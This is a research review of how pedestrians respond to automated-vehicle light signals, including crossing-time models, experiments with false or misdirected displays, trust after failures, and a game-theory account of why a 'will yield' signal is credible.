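Tran, Dey and Tomitsch (2026) argue in *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* that the field should put less effort into new prototypes and more into consolidating evidence and clarifying where researchers disagree. For crossing times, researchers could start by agreeing on when the display should come on relative to braking. It came on 10 metres before braking in the Minho experiment, 5.3 metres before in the German one, at the same moment in the headlight experiment, and after the vehicle had stopped in Colley and colleagues' experiment. These differences in timing alone could change crossing times by as much as the effects the researchers wanted to measure.

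### Did the displays reduce uncertainty?

Few experiments have measured uncertainty itself. The German researchers came closest by asking people after each trial how certain they had been about their decision. Their results are the best support for the theory so far, because the message changed both certainty and timing, while the status light changed neither. But the theory concerns what participants believed about the car beforehand, whereas they rated their confidence in their own decision, and did so after the car had behaved as expected.

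Continuous measures come closer to capturing when pedestrians are unsure. Lee and colleagues describe a test-track study by Dey and colleagues, in which people moved a slider to show how willing they were to cross as a car approached. The display affected their willingness when the car braked gently or early, but not when it braked hard or kept its speed. This pattern is promising because gentle braking is easier to miss or misread. However, willingness to cross reflects both what a person believes and how much risk she accepts.

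Crossing times can't fill this gap, because a display could make people start sooner without changing their beliefs much. They might just treat it as a green light. When Madigan and colleagues interviewed 31 of their participants, nine said the cyan band meant that the car was yielding or about to stop, ten said it was telling them to go, and ten said they had no idea what it meant. Some people gave more than one answer. Only the participants who said afterwards that the band had influenced them set off sooner when it was on. This shows that people had a fair idea of whether they were using the signal, but it doesn't show whether they used it as information or as an instruction.

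To test whether a display helps people cross sooner by removing doubt, an experimenter could freeze the scene just before and just after it comes on, and ask participants each time how likely the car is to stop. If the display works this way, the people whose estimates change most should also speed up most. If people who were already sure the car would stop speed up just as much, they are probably obeying the light.

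## How do pedestrians weigh a signal against the vehicle's movement?

A pedestrian who sees a car flash its headlights can also see how far away it is and whether it is slowing down. In many crossing experiments, every car that signalled that it would yield also stopped, so the results don't show what people do when the signal and the movement conflict. Researchers have addressed this by fitting models to crossing times and by staging encounters in which the signal doesn't reliably predict what the car will do.

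### Adding up the evidence

In *Variable-Drift Diffusion Models of Pedestrian Road-Crossing Decisions*, Pekkanen, Giles and colleagues (2021) model pedestrians as continuously accumulating noisy evidence that it is safe to cross, then setting off when the total reaches a threshold. Psychologists call this a drift-diffusion or evidence-accumulation model and have mostly used it to study simple choices in the laboratory.

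At each moment, the model calculates how much time the pedestrian seems to have before the car arrives. With the values that fitted the data best, this is

apparent time = T + 0.75 (D/13.9 − T) + 0.59 (T′ + 1) + 0.94 S

- T is the number of seconds the car would take to arrive at its present speed.
- D is its distance in metres. D/13.9 is how long it would take at 50 km/h, the speed the researchers assume pedestrians expect.
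- T′ is the rate at which T changes. At constant speed it is −1, because each second of waiting uses up a second of the gap, so the third term matters only if the car brakes or accelerates.
- S is 1 once the car has signalled that it will yield, and 0 before that.

The running total A then changes according to

dA/dt = −1.84 A + arctan(0.59 (apparent time − 1.64)) + noise

An apparent time above 1.64 seconds raises the total, A, and a shorter one lowers it. Because the arctan function levels off, a very long apparent time counts for only a little more than a long one. The first term makes old evidence fade. The simulated pedestrian starts to cross when A passes 0.84.

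Suppose a car 30 metres away, travelling at 10 metres per second, flashes its headlights and brakes just hard enough to stop level with the pedestrian.

| Source of evidence | Calculation | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Time to arrival | 30/10 | 3.00 |
| Distance | 0.75 × (2.16 − 3.00) | −0.63 |
| Braking | 0.59 × 0.5 | +0.30 |
| Headlight flash | 0.94 × 1 | +0.94 |
| Apparent time | | 3.61 |

At this moment the flash counts for about three times as much as the braking. The distance term is negative because the car is slower than the pedestrian expects, so it is closer than a car three seconds away usually is. For a fast car the term is positive, which is worrying because it means people are more willing to step out in front of a fast car than a slow one when both are three seconds away. Pekkanen and colleagues saw this in both their data and the model.

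#### Why people go early or late

Pedestrians tend to cross either as soon as a gap opens or when the car has almost stopped, and seldom in between. A possible explanation from the model is that a braking car is still getting closer, so its time to arrival at its current speed falls for most of the approach. If a car travelling at 13.3 metres per second starts to brake 38.5 metres away and stops 2.5 metres short of the pedestrian, its time to arrival falls from 2.9 seconds to a minimum of 1.4 when it is 5 metres away, then rises sharply as the car comes to rest. For a pedestrian who doesn't cross at once, the evidence for crossing therefore weakens for about four seconds, and a signal can make the most difference during this time.

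The model also explains why the flash helped most at short gaps in the Leeds headlight experiment. In the model, the flash always adds 0.94 seconds, but with a long gap most people have already gone, and the rest have so much time that a little more hardly matters.

#### How well the model fits

Pekkanen and colleagues first fitted the model to data from 20 people wearing a virtual reality headset, who pressed a button to cross in front of a single car that did not signal. They then kept those values for a second group of 40 people in a walk-in simulator and estimated only two parameters from the new data, one of them the weight of the flash. The second experiment used the same speeds, gaps and flashing headlights as the Leeds headlight experiment, so the 0.94 seconds shouldn't count as independent evidence that flashing the headlights works.

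For braking cars in the second experiment, the model's predicted average crossing time was off by 0.44 seconds without the flash and 0.52 seconds with it. These errors are as large as many of the effects researchers attribute to displays. The model was better at predicting how much time people saved when a car signalled or braked harder, accounting for 90% of the variation.

Braking gives pedestrians more time to cross, but by its estimate they crossed sooner than the extra time could explain. They seem to have read the braking as a sign of what the car was going to do.

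The model has clear weaknesses. It predicts a noticeable chance of crossing at short gaps that hardly any participant accepted, so it is unsuitable for estimating danger without further work. It uses one set of values for everybody, so it treats differences between cautious and bold people as random noise. Several of the fitted values also trade off against each other, which makes the individual values less reliable than the overall pattern. The model also gives the flash equal weight at any distance, although people find signals harder to see from far away.

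Researchers continue to revise models of this kind. *Pedestrians' road-crossing decisions* (Theisen, Schießl and Einhäuser, 2024) compared several versions. *Modelling cognitive load using drift-diffusion models in pedestrian street-crossing* (Ma, Yan and Ma, 2026) combined them with recordings of brain activity to study people crossing while mentally occupied with something else.

#### A pedestrian who only receives information

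The simulated pedestrian in this model waits for evidence and cannot seek it out, whereas an active inference agent could raise a hand or edge forward to find out what the driver intends. That ability doesn't always matter. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) switched off the value of information in its simulated driver, and the driver's emergency reactions hardly changed. The simpler model may likewise be good enough for a pedestrian who only watches.

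The approaches differ more in how they treat a signal's effect. For an agent with beliefs about the driver, a flash matters only as far as it distinguishes drivers who will stop from drivers who won't, whereas in the equation above it adds 0.94 seconds whatever the car is doing. Pekkanen and colleagues couldn't test whether the effect depends on what the car is doing, because every car that flashed in their data also stopped.

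### A car that slows for a red light

Lee, Sidorov and colleagues (2024), in *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?*, tested how pedestrians weigh a signal against movement, using a car that could be braking either for them or for a queue at a red light. Thirty people in virtual reality headsets stood beside a single-lane street, with two cars waiting at the light 34 metres to their left. Two more cars approached from the right at 30 mph, three seconds apart, and participants could cross between them. The first car always drove past to join the queue. As it passed, the second began to brake, 40 metres away.

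In 80% of trials, the second car braked at 2.43 m/s² and stopped 3 metres short of the pedestrian. In the other 20%, it braked more gently, at 1.52 m/s², and rolled past towards the red light. (One passage of the paper reverses these percentages, but its table of conditions and its analysis both fit 80% yielding.) Each participant did 30 trials with no signal, 30 with a slowly pulsing cyan light band and 30 with headlights that flashed three times. Nobody explained the signals to them. The analysis excluded one participant, whom the car had hit in 17 of the 18 trials where it didn't yield, leaving 29.

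Between 41% and 47% of the time, people crossed while the car was still more than 39 metres away, so its braking could have had little effect on their decision. The crossings that help show how people weigh a signal against the car's movement are those made when it was between 6 and 39 metres away, because it was slowing but people couldn't yet tell where it would stop.

| Signal | Crossed at 6–39 m, car yielding | Crossed at 6–39 m, car slowing for the light | Collisions |
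|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 11% | 2 |
| Light band | 21% | 7% | 1 |
| Flashing headlights | 34% | 17% | 11 |

Participants could tell to some extent from movement alone whether a car was yielding, since they crossed about twice as often when it was. Flashing the headlights increased crossing by about half or slightly more in both cases, and Lee and colleagues found no sign that the effect depended on whether the car was yielding. The flash made participants more willing to cross but did not improve their judgment of when to cross.

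In the headlight trials, every second car flashed, so the flash did not indicate which cars would stop. Anyone who had worked this out would have ignored it, but following the flash was reasonable at first, given how British drivers use it.

The crossing model suggests why the flash had so much influence. If its values carry over to this experiment, the yielding car's harder braking was worth only about 0.1 seconds more than the gentler braking when braking began, and about 0.3 seconds more by the time the car was 20 metres away. The flash was worth 0.94 seconds throughout.

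#### Later crossings and more collisions

People crossed in front of the car that didn't yield about 57% of the time, both with the headlights and with no signal. But the headlights made crossing more dangerous by leading some people to cross later. The car reached the crossing point about 3.8 seconds after the gap opened, still travelling at roughly 27 km/h. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second needs 3 seconds to cross this street, so they would be across before the car arrived if they left at once, but not if they hesitated for a second.

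When the car didn't yield, about 6% of trials with the headlight flash ended in a collision, compared with about 1% in the other two conditions. The difference was statistically significant, but the 14 collisions involved only five people, so the rate could be quite different with another group. The crossing percentages are better evidence for the effect of the flash because they reflect many more participants' behaviour.

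### What people learn about a signal

As the experiment went on, participants changed how they crossed. When the car yielded, their average crossing initiation time appeared to rise over the course of a block if the car had a signal and to fall if it had none. When the car was slowing for the red light, crossing initiation time fell.

A single change in behaviour could produce both trends in the trials with a signal. Suppose people learned to go either immediately or only once the car had nearly stopped. More waiting would raise the average when the car stopped. When it drove past, the people who waited would never cross, so the average would include only those who went immediately. Lee and colleagues interpret the results similarly, as a sign that participants stopped relying on the headlights alone.

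The collisions fit this interpretation. Of the 11 collisions in trials with headlights, nine happened in the first two non-yielding trials of a block. None happened to people who saw the headlights in their third and last block, after they had already met 12 cars that didn't yield. There were too few collisions to test this trend statistically. Outside a simulator, learning this way would risk serious injury.

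People may learn the same lesson more slowly on real roads. Lee and colleagues cite a study by Sheppard and colleagues in which drivers judged what other drivers were about to do. British drivers relied heavily on turn signals, while Malaysian drivers, who see more unreliable ones, paid more attention to how the other car moved. If that applies to pedestrians, the weight they give a signal depends partly on how reliably local drivers use it, and a figure such as 0.94 seconds for headlights in Britain can't be assumed to hold elsewhere.

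#### Is it familiarity or visibility?

The cyan light band made no detectable difference to crossing in this experiment, where people had three seconds to decide. In earlier research by Lee and colleagues, people rated how well each signal conveyed "I am giving way", and the band scored 3.93 out of 5, close to the headlights' 4.18. People could evidently work out what the band meant when asked. Headlights are easier to see, but the group thinks people also have to know a signal before they will act on it in a hurry.

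This suggests that asking people whether they understand a display is a poor way to predict whether they will use it. But if the familiar signal is also the brighter one, an experiment can't fully separate the effect of familiarity from that of brightness. Testing a bright signal with no established meaning, or a light band that people had been taught to read, would help separate them.

### A real van on a test track

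In *From Visions to Reality*, Lau, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) at the German Aerospace Center varied both the braking and the light signal of a Mercedes van. It had blacked-out windows and a hidden driver, and the 43 participants believed it was automated. The van approached at 30 km/h and stopped 7.5 metres from them, braking either gently from 27.5 metres away or harder from 20 metres. A cyan band under the windscreen was off, steadily lit or pulsing. Participants learned in advance that pulsing meant the van would yield, and they practised with the signal.

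People started to cross after 1.5 seconds on average with the pulsing light, 2.5 seconds with no light and 2.7 seconds with the steady one. A new light band can therefore have a large effect once people know what it means, even if they learned it only a few minutes earlier.

Lau and colleagues also report that people set off about a second sooner when the van braked late. However, they started the clock when the braking began. At 30 km/h the van needs 0.9 seconds to cover the extra 7.5 metres, so the clock started 0.9 seconds later in the late-braking trials. Measuring every trial from the moment the van was 27.5 metres away, which is also when the light began to pulse, gives a different picture:

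| Band | Braking from 27.5 m | Braking from 20 m |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 3.06 s | 2.84 s |
| Pulsing | 1.96 s | 1.98 s |

People set off about two seconds after the light started pulsing, however the van braked. On average, they seem to have timed their crossing by the light. When the van braked late, seven of the 43 set off before it had begun to brake.

Pedestrians still noticed the van's movement, because it affected their ratings. With the pulsing light, trust averaged 5.8 out of 7 when the van braked early and 5.2 when it braked late. People also felt a little safer crossing in front of the van when it braked early. People can dislike how a vehicle is driving and still do what its display suggests.

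The set-up favoured relying on the light. Participants were told to cross as soon as they could recognise the van's intention to yield. They wore ear muffs, so they couldn't hear the electric motor slowing the van, which would have been another cue on a street. The light was always accurate and participants had no reason to doubt it, so responding to it alone was a sensible strategy.

### Cars, buses and five countries

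In an earlier online study, Lau, Jipp and Oehl (2022), in *Toward a Holistic Communication Approach to an Automated Vehicle's Communication With Pedestrians*, included vehicles whose light was wrong. In Germany, 149 people watched videos of a small car or a bus approaching in a street without lane markings or traffic signs. It either slowed from 30 to 2 km/h or kept its speed, and the video stopped when it was 11 metres away. Participants then rated their willingness to cross from 1 to 7. Lau, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Implicit and Explicit Communication of Highly Automated Vehicles in Japan*, repeated the study with 99 people there. Both groups had learned beforehand what the pulsing light meant. These are their average ratings, with the car and the bus combined:

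| Sample | Slowing, no light | Slowing, pulsing light | Not slowing, no light | Not slowing, pulsing light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 3.9 | 5.7 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| Japan | 3.4 | 4.9 | 2.1 | 3.4 |

In the German sample, the light added about 1.8 points whether or not the vehicle was slowing, just as the crossing model adds a fixed amount for a flash. The Japanese participants were as willing to cross when a vehicle was 1.3 seconds away and pulsing its light as when it had almost stopped and showed no light.

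The participants might not all have stepped out, because ratings for the false signal varied widely and the average probably combines people who believed the light with people who didn't. An approaching vehicle also makes a weaker impression on video than on a road. In the test-track study by Dey and colleagues, the display made no difference when a real car kept its speed. However, both online studies excluded people who said they hadn't noticed any change in how the vehicles moved, and those people would probably have relied on the light most.

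The size of the vehicle mattered much less than the light. The German participants found the bus more threatening than the car, but were only slightly less willing to cross in front of it (3.45 for the bus, 3.59 for the car). The difference in Japan was not statistically significant. When the light falsely indicated that the vehicle would yield, German ratings for the car and the bus were practically identical.

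In Lau and colleagues' study, the false signal raised willingness to cross by about 1.3 points in Japan and 1.8 in Germany. They suggest that Japanese participants may have trusted the signal because people in Japan are used to following traffic rules, but these figures don't support a stronger effect in Japan.

*Highly Automated Vehicles' Implicitly and Explicitly Communicated Intents to Interact with Pedestrians* (Oehl, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2026) added Dutch and British samples to those from Germany, Japan and Singapore. Participants in all five countries responded similarly. They relied on the light to a potentially dangerous degree when it contradicted the vehicle's movement, and the strength of that reliance differed only slightly between countries. The conference abstract gives no sample sizes or averages, so it supports the direction of the effect more than its size. At least in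 Germany and Japan, the researchers had explained the light first, so the agreement between countries is better evidence that people respond similarly to a signal they have been taught than that people understand a light band without being taught.

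## What happens when a signal is wrong, missing or meant for someone else?

In the online studies in Germany and Japan, many people said they were willing to cross in front of a vehicle that falsely signalled it would yield, but rating one's willingness on a screen is easier than stepping off a kerb. Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020), in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, tested what people do when a display that has always been right is suddenly wrong.

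### A light that had always been right

Sixty people each completed 50 trials in the walk-in simulator at Leeds. They stood beside a single-lane road while an automated car came round a corner at 30 mph. The researchers had told them that a pulsing white light band meant the car was yielding, and that a car without the light might or might not yield. This was true for the first 36 trials. In trial 37 the band lit up when the car was 38 metres away, but the car kept its speed.

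Nineteen of the 53 people in the analysis, or 36%, were on the road when the car passed. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere between about a quarter and a half. In the 12 earlier trials when the car drove on without a light, these people were on the road only 4 times out of 636. The car's speed was the same in both cases, so the light must account for most of the difference. The analysis leaves out seven people who had often walked in front of cars that didn't yield, but the results for all 60 were generally similar.

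Lee and colleagues later summarised the result as about 30% of participants colliding with the car. The same figure appears in *External Human-Machine Interfaces can fail!* (Kaleefathullah, 2020), a thesis on the same experiment with slightly different exclusions. Both the thesis and the published paper count everyone who was on the road as the car passed, so the car hit fewer people than either figure suggests. Some people noticed in time that the car wasn't stopping and stepped back, and if it was driving in the middle of the lane, there was about 1.1 metres of free road on each side.

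Whether these people overtrusted the light depends on how reliable it was. They had little reason to doubt it, since it had been right all 19 times, counting one practice trial. But 19 correct signals in a row are still compatible with a signal that is wrong one time in seven, and nobody should accept that risk in front of a car going 30 mph. As in any simulator, some people may also have taken a risk they would have avoided on a street.

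After 12 more trials in which the light signaled correctly, it failed again. This time only five people were on the road and, according to Kaleefathullah, all five had also been on the road during the first failure. Most people, but not all, had evidently learned from a single failure.

The experiment also tested a possible remedy, turning the light on only after the car has begun to brake. For half of the participants the light normally came on one second before braking, and for the other half one second after. The researchers expected the early light to be more dangerous because it gets people used to setting off before the car slows down. People who saw the early light crossed sooner in ordinary trials, but in the first failure 10 of 28 were on the road, compared with 9 of 25 in the other group.

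In the second failure, all five people came from the group used to the late light. Kaleefathullah and colleagues suggest that the early light had given people time to learn to wait and check that the car was slowing, while the late light had not. The same five people were in both failures, so the difference may reflect who they were more than the timing. Either way, the experiment gives no reason to think a later light protects people when it is wrong.

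### When is a false signal most dangerous?

Schumann and colleagues tested their simulated driver in a similar situation by programming another car to signal that it would yield and then drive on. Both cars were travelling at 10 metres per second, and the researchers varied the simulated driver's lead from 0 to 10 metres. Collisions occurred mostly when the lead was between about 3.5 and 5.5 metres.

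With a larger lead, the simulated driver didn't need the other car to yield. Two cars on crossing paths at the same speed miss each other if one is ahead by about 7 metres, a car's length plus a car's width. A driver with a lead of 6 metres can gain the rest by accelerating slightly.

When the lead was smaller, the trailing car was closer to the intersection, so its signal became implausible sooner, when the simulated driver still had room to stop.

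Between these limits, the signal was believable for too long. In one run with a lead of 4 metres, the simulated driver began to accelerate gently after 4.4 seconds because the other car seemed certain to brake. By 5.8 seconds it had switched to braking, but by then it was less than 7 metres from the point where the paths crossed and could no longer avoid the collision.

The exact limits depend on the speeds and on how the researchers set up the model, and nobody has compared them with human drivers. The explanation should also apply to a pedestrian, however. A false signal is most dangerous when the car could plausibly still stop but would arrive before she is across. In the simulator at Leeds, a person walking at 1.4 metres per second needed 3 seconds to cross the road. For a car travelling at 30 mph, this gives:

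| Distance when the false signal appears | Time until the car arrives | Braking needed to stop 3 metres short | Result of believing the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 1.1 s | 7.5 m/s², an emergency stop | Dangerous, but the signal is hard to believe |
| 38 m | 2.8 s | 2.6 m/s², ordinary braking | Dangerous, and the signal is easy to believe |
| 80 m | 6.0 s | 1.2 m/s², gentle braking | She has time to cross anyway |

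In the study by Kaleefathullah and colleagues, the light came on when the car was 38 metres away, so even someone who set off immediately would still have been on the road when the car arrived. Their 36% is therefore probably closer to a worst case than to what would happen if displays failed at random distances.

### Trust falls, but people keep crossing

People still relied on the display after a frightening failure. Their average trust in the car fell to about 2 on a scale from 1 to 10 in the trials where the light was wrong, but recovered almost completely as soon as the light was right again. Among people used to the early light, trust in a lit car that braked from 33 metres averaged 7.8 before the first failure and 6.5 in the trials after it. These people also entered the road somewhat later than before.

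*Should automated vehicles communicate their state or intent?* (2024) reports a video experiment with a similar result. After an automated vehicle failed to yield, trust dropped sharply. Participants soon crossed as they had before, but their trust took longer to recover. Low trust ratings are therefore weak evidence that people will be careful.

One failure may not be enough to change pedestrians' habits. In *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians' Trust*, Hensch, Kreißig and colleagues (2022) showed 36 people videos of an automated car in a car park. Participants imagined wanting to walk across an empty parking space. A light bar in the windscreen either stayed steady, meaning only that the car was driving itself, or swept from side to side, meaning that it would let them cross. The light was right in the first 18 trials and wrong in 6 of the next 18.

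Trust averaged 4.75 out of 7 at the start, rose to 5.32 after the correct trials and fell to 4.04 after the trials with malfunctions. People also felt less safe and said they were watching the display more closely, although they had already rated their vigilance at 88 out of 100. The final trust rating was still at the middle of the scale, which is quite high for a signal that had just been wrong a third of the time. In half of the malfunctions the car's ordinary turn indicator was wrong too, so the new light may not have caused all of the lost trust.

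The 17 participants aged 65 or over trusted the display more than the younger ones throughout (5.2 on average, compared with 4.3), and malfunctions lowered their opinion of its usefulness less. Hensch and colleagues see a tendency towards overreliance, which would be worrying because older people walk more slowly and suffer worse injuries. But the researchers analysed ratings given from memory after 18 trials, not crossing decisions, so the study doesn't show that older people would have stepped out more often.

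### When the display stays dark

Once people know that a display lights up when a car yields, they can also learn something from a display that stays dark. How much they learn depends on how reliable the display is and how many cars have one.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of cars yield at a certain place and that every car has a display. The display lights up for 95% of the cars that yield and, because of faults, for 1% of those that don't. Out of 1,000 cars, 600 yield, and 570 of those show the light. Of the 400 that don't yield, 4 show it. If a pedestrian sees the light, the chance that the car will yield is 570/574, or 99.3%. The other 426 cars show no light, and only 30 of them yield, so a dark display lowers the chance from 60% to 30/426, or 7%.

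If only some cars have a display and she can't tell which, a dark car is much harder to interpret:

| Cars with a display | Chance that a lit car yields | Chance that a dark car yields |
|---|---|---|
| All | 99.3% | 7% |
| Half | 99.3% | 44% |
| One in 20 | 99.3% | 59% |

While displays are rare, the lack of a lit display is almost no evidence about whether a car will yield. If a pedestrian assumes that every car without one won't yield, she will wait for many cars that would have let her cross.

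The example also shows that a display can be very informative and still not reliable enough to follow blindly. A light that is right 99.3% of the time is wrong about once in 143 times. Someone who crossed whenever she saw it, without checking whether the car was slowing, would soon walk in front of a moving car.

A missing light is the more common fault in this example, affecting 30 cars in 1,000 rather than 4, but it usually delays the pedestrian by only a few seconds. It therefore seems sensible to design displays to go dark when they malfunction. This works only if a dark display means that pedestrians shouldn't rely on the car to stop. In the car park videos, the dangerous malfunction was a light that stayed steady when it should have changed. The steady light gave the pedestrian reason to expect that the car would drive past, but it turned into the space she wanted to cross.

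#### "I am braking" or "I intend to yield"

Pedestrians can also infer different things from a dark display depending on the message it would have shown. *Should automated vehicles communicate their state or intent?* compared a display meaning "I am braking" with one meaning "I intend to yield to you". People watched an approaching vehicle and indicated when they would start to cross. Both displays helped them recognise that the vehicle was yielding. Both also drew their attention to the vehicle's failure to yield when the display stayed dark.

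Participants repeatedly took the braking display to mean that the vehicle was yielding when it was only slowing down. The signal was accurate, but participants wanted to know whether the vehicle would yield. A car that slows for a red light, as in Lee and colleagues' experiment, would also light up a braking display, whereas a display of intent could stay dark. Participants rated the two displays equally good to use, so ratings alone would not have revealed the problem.

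A display of intent will probably be wrong more often than a display of braking, because the vehicle's software has to determine why it is slowing and for whom, rather than only measure its own speed. A short video experiment with scripted vehicles can't measure this difference.

#### Should a car signal that it won't yield?

A car could also display a separate message when it won't yield. In the example above, a pedestrian who saw this message would know that the car had a working display. If the message appeared whenever the yielding light was off, the pedestrian's estimate of the chance that the car will yield would fall to 7%, even if only one car in 20 were equipped.

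In *Investigating the Need for Explicit Communication of Non-Yielding Intent through eHMIs* (2022), Dey, Habibovic and colleagues used videos to test whether a car needs to signal explicitly that it will not yield. One display told the 25 participants this explicitly, and another left them to infer it. Both led to better crossing decisions than no display, with no significant difference between the two in ambiguous situations. Participants tended to prefer the explicit message, as long as it looked clearly different from the yielding one.

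With only 25 people, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. It also can't show what happens in mixed traffic, where an explicit message should help most. There is better evidence that the messages need to be clearly different, because some people in the Minho team's earlier experiment seem to have read a "not yielding" signal as an invitation to cross.

### A signal meant for someone else

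A signal can be correct for one person and mislead another, and better sensors wouldn't prevent this. Kaleefathullah and colleagues point out that a pedestrian might see a yielding light from a car that is going to stop for somebody further down the road. For her, the result is the same as in the fault they staged, because the light is on but the car drives past her.

When several pedestrians are near a vehicle, they may not know which of them its signal is for. Tran, Parker and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles*, cite a review that calls this the most pressing problem in such situations. Designers have proposed showing the message on a device only one person sees, such as a phone or augmented-reality glasses. This would make it clear whom the message is for, but people without the device would get no message.

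#### One car stops and the next one doesn't

Signals can also mislead a pedestrian about other vehicles. Suppose a car in the near lane stops and its display shows that it is yielding. The pedestrian is now less uncertain about that car, but she has learned nothing about the far lane, where a second car may be approaching.

Her crossing may even be as dangerous as before. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 2% chance that the near car won't stop, and a 5% chance that a car is coming in the far lane and won't stop. If she normally spots nine out of ten such far-lane cars, her total risk of walking in front of a car is about 2% + 0.5% = 2.5%. The display reduces the risk from the near car to 0.1%. But if it also makes her look less carefully, so that she spots only half of the far-lane cars, the risk from them rises to 2.5% and her total risk to about 2.6%.

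The display has high epistemic value about whether one car will stop, but the pedestrian's safety depends on every vehicle that could reach her. A model that counts only the reduction in uncertainty about that car will overestimate how useful the display is to her.

Ye and colleagues used eye-tracking to test whether displays draw attention away from other cars. On their virtual street, cars in the near lane yielded and cars in the next lane did not. They counted a person as misled by the yielding car's display if she spent less time looking at the cars in the next lane, and less time waiting for them, than was normal when the yielding car had no display. By this measure, the display misled people 22.5% of the time.

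That figure measures how people looked and waited, not how many of them a car would have hit. Someone who glanced briefly at a slow car and judged it correctly would also count as misled. The cars were going only 14.4 km/h, so a short glance may often have been enough.

Instructions such as "Walk" led to more misjudgements than messages about the vehicle, such as "Braking", when only the cars in one lane had a yielding message. But the messages about the vehicle were more demanding and drew more glances to cars in the other lane. For a designer, changing the wording therefore seems to reduce one problem but create another.

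#### Linking the displays

If the problem is that each display covers only one car, the cars could share information and show a common message. Tran and colleagues tested this in virtual reality with 32 people, who crossed a two-lane street with traffic from both directions. An automated car in the near lane always stopped for them. In the far lane, either an automated car yielded, a human-driven car yielded, or no car yielded.

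With unlinked displays, each automated car projected a green zebra crossing onto its own lane when it stopped. With linked displays, only one car projected a crossing, and the crossing stayed red until the other lane was safe too. Each person completed three trials with each kind of display and three with none, for 96 trials per condition.

| Display | Average crossing initiation time | Collisions in the near lane | Collisions in the far lane |
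|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 s | 0 | 7 |
| Unlinked | 10.5 s | 0 | 10 |
| Linked | 12.2 s | 0 | 12 |

People felt safer with either kind of display than with none, and the unlinked displays made them set off about two seconds sooner, but neither kind reduced collisions. The experiment shows how people can feel safer while the main danger, here the far lane, remains. The differences between 7, 10 and 12 could easily be due to chance, so they don't show that displays made crossing more dangerous.

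In interviews, participants attributed 13 of the 29 collisions to misjudging distance or time, partly because of the headset's limits. They attributed another 10 to assuming that vehicles, especially automated ones, would stop or slow down for them. Only three collisions involved misreading a display. In all three, the displays were unlinked, and participants took the green crossing in one lane to mean that the whole street was safe. These answers suggest that overtrust in automated cars may cause more collisions than overtrust in their displays, and a better display won't necessarily correct it.

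The red crossing was meant to signal that pedestrians could cross but should be careful, and it confused people. Of the 16 participants who hadn't been told about linked displays, six were reluctant to cross at all, and seven crossed as usual because they saw a zebra crossing and a stopped car. Only two took it as a reason to pay more attention. Red already means "stop", so it is a poor choice for a warning that still allows people to cross, and a different design might work better.

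Linking vehicles also has a weakness that the experiment wasn't designed to test. If one car signals for the whole street, a single mistake about another vehicle gives the pedestrian false information about every lane. The design keeps the crossing red when the connection is poor, which is cautious, but pedestrians may learn to ignore a red signal that often stays on when the road is clear.

### Teaching people, and braking for them

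Several of these researchers recommend educating the public. Kaleefathullah and colleagues would teach pedestrians that a display may be meant for someone else, and Hensch and colleagues would inform them about the signals in advance. There is little evidence that this prevents collisions. Tran and colleagues explained linked displays to half of their participants several days beforehand. The explanation improved understanding, and ten of those 16 people took the red crossing as a reminder to be vigilant. But they still had 13 collisions, compared with 16 in the other group.

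Education can also cause mistakes. One of the three people who misread a green crossing had been taught about linked displays and assumed the unlinked ones worked the same way. In the Leeds experiment, the researchers had told participants that the light meant the car was yielding, which probably made them more willing to follow it. Lessons that explain only what a signal means may increase overtrust. Researchers could usefully test whether people who have also been told how signals fail are less likely to step out the first time one fails.

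Automatic emergency braking doesn't depend on what pedestrians know. The simulated car at Leeds didn't brake for people who stepped in front of it, and Tran and colleagues left emergency braking out so that they could attribute collisions to the displays. On a real road, emergency braking could make a large difference. If someone steps out one second after a false light appears at 38 metres, a car travelling at 30 mph is still about 25 metres away. If the car reacts within half a second and brakes hard, at 8 metres per second squared, it needs about 18 metres to stop.

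Many of the people who followed the false light at Leeds might therefore have been safe in front of a car that noticed them immediately. This protection is weakest if the display and the brakes rely on the same faulty perception. If a car signals to a pedestrian further along the road because it hasn't detected a nearer one, it won't brake for the nearer one either.

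## Why should anyone believe a signal?

The simulated cars in Schumann and colleagues' model signal truthfully because the researchers penalized them heavily for doing anything else. Real road users may have reason to mislead each other. For example, when a driver and a pedestrian are both in a hurry, each wants to go first and might gain by deceiving the other.

### A game of chicken at the kerb

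Game theorists call this kind of encounter a game of chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and whoever swerves loses. The table gives a version for a crossing, with invented numbers. Losses are in seconds, so a collision counts as the delay a person would accept to avoid it. The pedestrian's result comes first in each cell.

| | Driver goes | Driver waits |
|---|---|---|
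| Pedestrian goes | −10,000, −1,000 | 0, −4 |
| Pedestrian waits | −4, 0 | −6, −6 |

Waiting costs four seconds if the other party goes at once, and six if both wait and have to sort it out.

In two of the four outcomes, one party goes and the other waits. Game theorists call these Nash equilibria because neither party could do better by changing their own choice alone. Each party prefers the one in which they go first. In a third equilibrium, both choose at random. With these numbers, the driver goes about once in 1,700 encounters and the pedestrian about once in 170, so they nearly always deadlock. A signal that settled who goes first would reduce their combined loss from 12 seconds to 4.

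A driver who has decided to wait at a crossing has a reason to signal honestly, because he will wait longer if the pedestrian doesn't go. In this respect the crossing differs from textbook chicken, where a player who backs down is better off if the other backs down too.

### When is cheap talk worth believing?

Economists call a message cheap talk if it takes no money or effort to send, doesn't bind the sender and can't be verified. A wave or a lit display is close to cheap talk. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue that such messages can still be informative if the sender and the receiver want compatible outcomes. Their example is a job applicant who knows her own ability. The employer can believe what she says about it if she would be miserable in a job that is too hard for her, but learns nothing from her claim to be highly able if she wants the better-paid job regardless of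 her ability.

Farrell and Rabin propose two tests for messages about what the sender is going to do. A message is self-committing if the sender would want to carry it out once the receiver believed it. It is self-signalling if the sender wants the receiver to believe it only when it is true.

"I will yield" passes both tests at the crossing. If the pedestrian believes it, she crosses, and the driver then wants to wait. A driver who intends to keep going doesn't want her to believe it, because she would step out in front of him.

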